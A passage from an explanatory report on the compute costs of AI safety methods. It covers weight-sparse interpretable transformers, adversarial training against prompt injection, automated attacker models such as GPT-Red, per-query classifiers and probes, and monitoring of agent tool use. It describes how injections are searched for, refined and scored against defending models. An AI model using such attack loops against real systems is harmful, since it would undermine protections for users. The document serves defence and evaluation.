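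A factor of 3 would still be useful, but most developers would save less, because the estimate takes the best possible dense loss as its target. That is the loss at which more compute no longer helps, and a dense model uses a lot of compute on the last small improvements before reaching it. A developer willing to accept a slightly higher loss would therefore save less by using sparsity. The estimates for 13 and 130 billion unique tokens also extend the formula far beyond the data used to fit it.

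### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI were willing to use much more compute for training to get models that people could understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code, with as few as one weight in a thousand non-zero. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The model started dense, and the number of non-zero weights fell steadily over the first half of training. A weight at zero still received a gradient, so it could become non-zero again if it became useful.

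To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss.

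The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string. In another circuit, the model measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the whole text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, so the weakness revealed by the circuit was not specific to sparse models.

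Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If that held for the 8-billion-parameter baseline, training would cost $290 million to $2.9 billion. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, so even spending that much might not produce a readable model of that size.

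Better software could recover only part of this. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its circuits for dense matrix multiplication and about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits, which can skip scattered zeros. The researchers found that the flexible circuits were faster only when less than 1% of the weights were non-zero. Their method also needs the gradient of every weight, including the zeros, to decide which weights to keep. By the compute rule, those gradients take 2NT of the 6NT FLOPs in a training pass, so skipping all the other work would make training at most three times faster.

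### Bridges to existing models

A readable model is more useful if it explains a model that people already use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a frozen dense one, with "bridges" between them before each attention and feed-forward block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. Besides the usual pretraining loss, training minimises two kinds of error:

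- the difference between the converted activations and the real ones
- the change in the dense model's predictions when the text passes through one model up to a bridge and through the other after it

In a four-layer sparse model, the researchers found the unit that represents the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

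Bridges don't remove the compute penalty, because the developer still has to train the sparse model. The researchers suggest limiting the compute by training the sparse model only on an important kind of behaviour, such as refusal or deception.

### Attempts to lower the penalty

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) describes Jacob Drori's code for training weight-sparse models, which runs about three times faster than OpenAI's. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than dense models, though on one of three tasks the difference was small and some sparse models showed no advantage. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes another Drori design, which joins a sparse core to a dense output layer and loses less ability than a fully sparse model.

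Drori also found that a small circuit can misrepresent the model it came from. One model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences about two people. When both people had the same gender, the model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits extracted from it got nearly all of those sentences wrong. Drori could also find a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Drori blames the search for circuits rather than sparse training itself. The 16-fold reduction depends on a similar search, so it needs to be confirmed with a stricter test of whether the circuits match the model.

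Starting from a trained dense model takes less compute. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, AB, chosen to give nearly the same outputs on sample text. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few inputs and outputs, which a researcher can study or switch off separately.

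They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and compared the result with a model they had trained sparse from the start. Both models had 26.8 million non-zero weights in these matrices.

| Method | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation only | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Factorisation and fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from the start | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

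Factorisation with fine-tuning matched sparse training with 0.7% of the tokens. On two of four tasks, the two methods gave circuits that were about equally small for a given effect, and on the other two only the factorised model gave useful circuits. The token count excludes GPT-2's pretraining, so this comparison has the same limitation as comparing pruning a checkpoint with training from scratch. This limitation matters little to a researcher who wants to understand an existing model. About 32% of the entries in the factorised model's matrices were also still nonzero, compared with one weight in a thousand in OpenAI's sparsest models.

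Yan and colleagues also factorised a single matrix in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but they haven't shown that the method works on a whole model of that size. As of November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists high training compute and the limit of tens of millions of non-zero weights as open problems for weight-sparse training.

### Why mixture-of-experts models pay off

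Mixture-of-experts models also leave most of their weights idle for each token, yet developers use them widely. Each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. By the 6NT rule, training it takes about 1/18 as much arithmetic per token as training a dense model of the same total size.

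GPUs can achieve most of this saving because the weights within each expert are dense, so the hardware multiplies ordinary matrices for the chosen experts and skips the others. A model with 37 billion non-zero weights scattered among 671 billion positions would need the same number of useful multiplications, but with ordinary GPU software it would run no faster than a dense 671-billion-parameter model.

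However, a model with scattered zeros needs less memory than a mixture-of-experts model, as Frantar and colleagues point out. A mixture-of-experts model must store every expert, because the next token may be routed to any of them. At 16 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes about 1.3 TB. The model with scattered zeros would take about 160 GB, including a map of the zeros' positions that uses 1 bit per weight. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore better suited to data centres, where the weights can be split across many GPUs, than to phones or single GPUs.

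Developers can also skip zeros in the activations instead of the weights. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU code that does this during training, storing the feed-forward blocks' activations, which are mostly zero, in compressed form. Gao and colleagues propose combining mixture-of-experts with sparse weights, so that the router skips whole experts and each remaining expert is easier to interpret.

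## Deciding whether cost is what limits use

Developers may leave a method out of large models because it takes too much compute, because it works badly, or because they can get the same benefit another way. Rejecting a method that works because of the compute it needs, or adopting it soon after that requirement falls, would suggest that compute is the reason. If developers use the compute-heavy version anyway, or ignore a version that needs almost no compute, something else must be limiting the method's use.

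### What developers use

The largest developers already use adversarial training. Most of what they have published about it since 2025 concerns prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in what the model reads.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. They used automated searches to write thousands of successful injections, generated safe answers by adding a warning to the prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. They say the data went into Gemini's training mixture because the model's general ability did not noticeably fall, so by their account the decision depended on whether the training harmed the model rather than on how much compute it took.

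Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train Claude to resist prompt injections in simulated web pages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent. OpenAI retrains the agent on the attacks that work.

A much larger attacker followed in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it against several defending models at once. One round runs as follows:

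1. Choose a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and one place where it may insert text, such as a single search result.
2. Let the attacker draft an attack, try it on the defender, read the response and revise, until it submits a final version.
3. Reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
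5. Reward the attacker if the attack worked, and the defender if it ignored the attack and finished the task. Then update both models.

Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, but they give no FLOP figure. The compute used could be a much larger share of pretraining compute than the 0.06% estimated for the *SecPO* run.

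OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, credits new training techniques for the model's greater resistance to jailbreaks but doesn't describe the techniques. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

| Model | Adversarial training | Reported result | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on optimised injections | Average attack success of 42%, compared with 89% for Gemini 2.0 | Undisclosed |
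| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reinforcement learning on injections in simulated web pages | 1% attack success in browser use | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.6 | Reinforcement learning on attacks from GPT-Red | Resists 96% of attacks that imitate its own reasoning, compared with 5% for GPT-5.1 | Attacker only, and only relative to other OpenAI runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed | Refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests | Undisclosed |

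The Gemini averages cover three attacks in two scenarios. The results for different companies aren't comparable, because each company chose its own attacks.

These disclosures are strong evidence that cost does not keep adversarial training out of frontier models. None of the methods they describe uses continuous attacks, even though a CAT run on a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $20. CAT is weak against reworded requests, and training with continuous attacks has given poor results against hidden instructions. These weaknesses are more likely reasons for the omission than the price.

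Contrastive learning is the standard way to train image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP, and the embedding models behind many search systems. Developers have found several ways around its memory limit. Contrastive training for safety is inexpensive. The triplet-loss run on Llama 3 8B cost at most $24, so developers who don't use the method probably have a reason other than cost.

Pruning was not widely adopted even where it cost little. Red Hat retrained Sparse Llama for about $1,700, but vLLM later dropped its support for such models. Weight-sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary training, and it is the only method here that compute alone would rule out for a large model.

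### Costs outside the FLOP count

A search for attacks can be slow even when it takes little arithmetic. The *SecPO* run had about 75 batches with 30 rounds of search each, or about 2,250 sequential rounds. It took 18 hours, or about 29 seconds per round, including a share of the time for weight updates. The attacker, the defended model and the judge take turns within each round, so adding GPUs speeds up only the defended model's turn. The wait is longer for agents, because OpenAI's attacker for Atlas targets tasks with tens or even hundreds of steps and needs the simulated agent's response before it can improve the attack.

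Testing adds to the computation required. Shi and colleagues needed 125,188 queries to build one of their successful attacks on Gemini 2.0. Developers can't skip this work, because attacks built for one model can understate another's vulnerability. In Shi and colleagues' tests, injections written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and only 18% against Gemini 2.5, but the TAP attack, run directly against Gemini 2.5, succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. *SecPO* reports that the high cost of adaptive tests limited how systematically it could check the effect of its training settings.

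Developers then have to repeat much of the work for each new model. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors on every production model since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). Both accounts imply at least four models in about half a year. Anthropic likewise ran new prompt-injection tests for Claude Opus 5. Developers can use a trained attacker on several models, which spreads some of the work across them.

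Staff time can cost more than the GPUs. People have to build realistic tasks, write the checks that catch invalid attacks and read the results. They also do red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming one defence that Anthropic tested in 2025. At an assumed $100 per hour, that would cost about $174,000, or 300 times the $576 GPU bill for the *SecPO* run. OpenAI says it built GPT-Red partly because human red-teaming is slow.

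Limited access to GPUs restricts research outside the large companies. It limited model size in *Robustness in Both Domains*, the dataset of Xing and colleagues, and the attack tests of Simko and colleagues. Researchers also need models that will write attacks. *SecPO* reports that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help write them, while several Chinese open-weight models still agree. Money does not solve this problem, although a company can use its own unreleased models.

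### Defences that charge per query

Instead of training the model to resist attacks, a developer can add a defence that runs on every query. The defence requires little or no training of the main model, but the total compute it uses grows with the number of queries.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced one such defence. Separate models screen the prompt and the answer and block harmful exchanges, after training on examples generated from written rules. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised compute by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

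*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra compute and refusals made the system less practical to deploy. This is the clearest example of compute limiting the use of a defence that works, although the defence is an alternative to adversarial training and over-refusal was part of the problem.

Their later version starts with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations that the main model has already produced. It needs about two FLOPs for each activation it reads. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers of width 4,096, that comes to:

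2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 FLOPs per token

The model uses about 16 billion FLOPs per token, so the probe adds less than 0.002% to that. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic in Anthropic's trial, go to a larger classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. The table shows the four systems Anthropic compared, with compute relative to the first.

| System | Relative compute | Serious weaknesses found | Red-teaming attempts | Production queries refused |
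|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A weakness counts as serious if one attack strategy gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Red-teamers found too few serious weaknesses to rank the systems by robustness. At the two-stage system's rate, for example, they would be expected to find 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one could easily be chance. The evidence for the fall in compute is much stronger. If the first system adds 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model, the last adds 0.8%, which agrees with the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.

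Anthropic ran the system that needs less compute on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. This only loosely fits the prediction that a developer adopts a defence once it needs less compute. The run was a shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without acting on the result. The refusal rate had also fallen, so the compute savings may not have been the only reason for the run.

The overhead may exceed 1% when the protected model is small. If 5.5% of traffic goes to a classifier as large as the model it protects, the overhead is about 5.5%. Keeping it near 1% for an 8-billion-parameter model would limit the classifier to about 1.5 billion parameters, and one that small might miss more attacks. The classifiers also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would not stop a hidden instruction to forward someone's email, because the forwarded text itself may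 be harmless.

Developers also accept higher overheads when they think the protection is worth it. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost", but doesn't say how much compute this takes.

Letting a model reason for longer is another defence that adds computation to every query. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without any adversarial training for the tasks. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks approached zero, with important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when an attacker could see the reasoning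 steps. McDonald and colleagues found that extra reasoning mainly helps models that are already fairly robust. It therefore works better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement.

The defence that needs the least computation may be a sentence in the prompt. Shi and colleagues tested a warning not to reveal the user's private information. In the scenario with calendar events, the TAP attack succeeded 100% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 94.6% against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. With the warning, the rates were 10.8% and 6.2%. In this test, the warning lowered the success rate far more than adversarial training did while adding only a few tokens, and combining the two worked best. The warning can also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, so it should be tested on harmless tasks too.

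### Comparing a one-off cost with a running one

Adversarial training costs the same whether the model goes on to process a million tokens or a trillion. For a training stage of R FLOPs, a model with N parameters and a per-query defence that adds a share v to the compute, the two cost the same after:

break-even tokens = R / (2N × v)

The *SecPO* run took roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOPs. An 8-billion-parameter model uses 1.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per token, so a 1% overhead adds 1.6 × 10^8:

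(4 × 10^20) / (1.6 × 10^8) = 2.5 × 10^12 tokens

The last column of the table shows how long 100 H100s would take to generate that many tokens, at the speed Qin measured for the dense 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Per-query defence | Overhead | Break-even | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later classifiers | 1% | 2.5 trillion tokens | 34 days |
| First classifiers | 23.7% | 105 billion | 1.4 days |
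| Reasoning that doubles the tokens processed | 100% | 25 billion | 8 hours |

If training compute grows in proportion to model size, N cancels out and the break-even point stays the same. Reusing attacks greatly reduces the number of tokens needed to break even. Training Qwen3.6-27B on the attacks from the Llama run took about 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, the same compute that a 1% overhead on that model would add over about 150 billion tokens.

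How long a model stays in service also affects the comparison. A developer who replaces an 8-billion-parameter model every two months, and repeats the full search each time, needs to process about 42 billion tokens a day before training uses less compute than a defence with a 1% overhead. These figures count only GPU compute and assume that both defences give the same protection, which they rarely do.

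### A decision procedure

A developer can settle most cases by working through six steps in order:

1. **Name the benefit.** Write down which failure the method should prevent and how often it may still happen. "Hidden instructions in a web page succeed against fewer than one task in ten" is specific enough to test, whereas "more robust" is not.
2. **Estimate the bill.** Calculate the FLOPs, then add outside models, tests, staff time and the number of times the work will have to be repeated.
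3. **Find the binding resource.** This is the one that runs out first, which could be memory, elapsed time, money or people. A method that saves another resource won't help.
4. **Try the least expensive version.** Use published attacks, an adapter or a model that someone else has already defended.
5. **Test it adaptively.** Run attacks against the defended model itself, including kinds that the training did not use, and check that it still answers harmless requests.
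6. **Compare it with the substitute.** Give a warning, a classifier or longer reasoning the same tests, and work out the break-even point from the expected traffic.

If the low-compute version fails in step 5, the developer should find out why before running the full one. More search can help if the model fails against stronger versions of attacks it trained on. If it fails against a different kind of attack, the training data needs to change first.

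### A university group with eight GPUs

Suppose a group wants an assistant built on Qwen3.6-27B to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. By the earlier estimate, training with a new search for attacks would take about 970 GPU-hours. That is five days on eight H200s and $1,940 at $2 per GPU-hour, before charges for outside models. The group has enough memory, since the frozen weights take 54 GB and can be split across its GPUs. The limit is elapsed time, because the group could try only about one setting a week.

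A training run that reuses the published attacks takes 7 hours and costs about $112, so the group could try three settings a day. It could also skip training and download the defended model released with *SecPO*. *SecPO* estimates that an adaptive test with 80 agent tasks and up to 800 attempts per task costs less than $200 with inexpensive attacker and judge models. One test could therefore cost more than one training run, so the group should reserve money for several tests.

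The group should run the same test on the warning first, because it needs no training. If the assistant processes a billion tokens a year, even a 23.7% overhead would take only about 26 GPU-hours a year, less than half the 56 needed to train on the reused attacks. Based on compute alone, a per-query defence is therefore the better choice. Training makes more sense if the other defences fail the test or if the group plans to publish the model, because anyone who downloads it can leave out a warning or a classifier.

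A lack of compute does not stop this group from using adversarial training, but it would stop the group from training an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red or finding out how much more protection training against it would give.

### A frontier developer

Suppose a company wants its browser agent to resist prompt injection. Its model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and processes a trillion tokens a day. These are round numbers for illustration. A 1% overhead would take 2 × 10^21 FLOPs a day, or 1.2 × 10^23 over two months. The company could therefore use about 300 times the compute of the *SecPO* run on each new model before a 1% overhead would take less compute.

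At the GPU speed and price assumed for the *SecPO* run, that much compute would cost about $170,000. The time available before a release, or the availability of people to build the tasks and check the attacks, is more likely to limit use than this cost.

Adversarial training takes less compute if it replays attacks from the previous model or has an existing model write new ones. Wallace and colleagues compared attackers that learned during training with ones that did not, and those that learned produced the most robust defenders. This supports spending the extra compute to train an attacker once simpler ones stop finding weaknesses.

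A model should be tested by attackers that played no part in its training. According to OpenAI, about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections still works against GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-Red also wrote attacks used to train the model. A better sign is that GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in a set from a 2025 competition, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. Those attacks were not written against GPT-5.6, so the company should also pay people to attack the new model directly.

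A company of this size can afford both adversarial training and per-query defences. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers, and Shi and colleagues recommend defences at several levels because training can't cover every attack. The company should therefore measure how many attacks each defence stops that the others miss, and drop a defence only if that number is zero.
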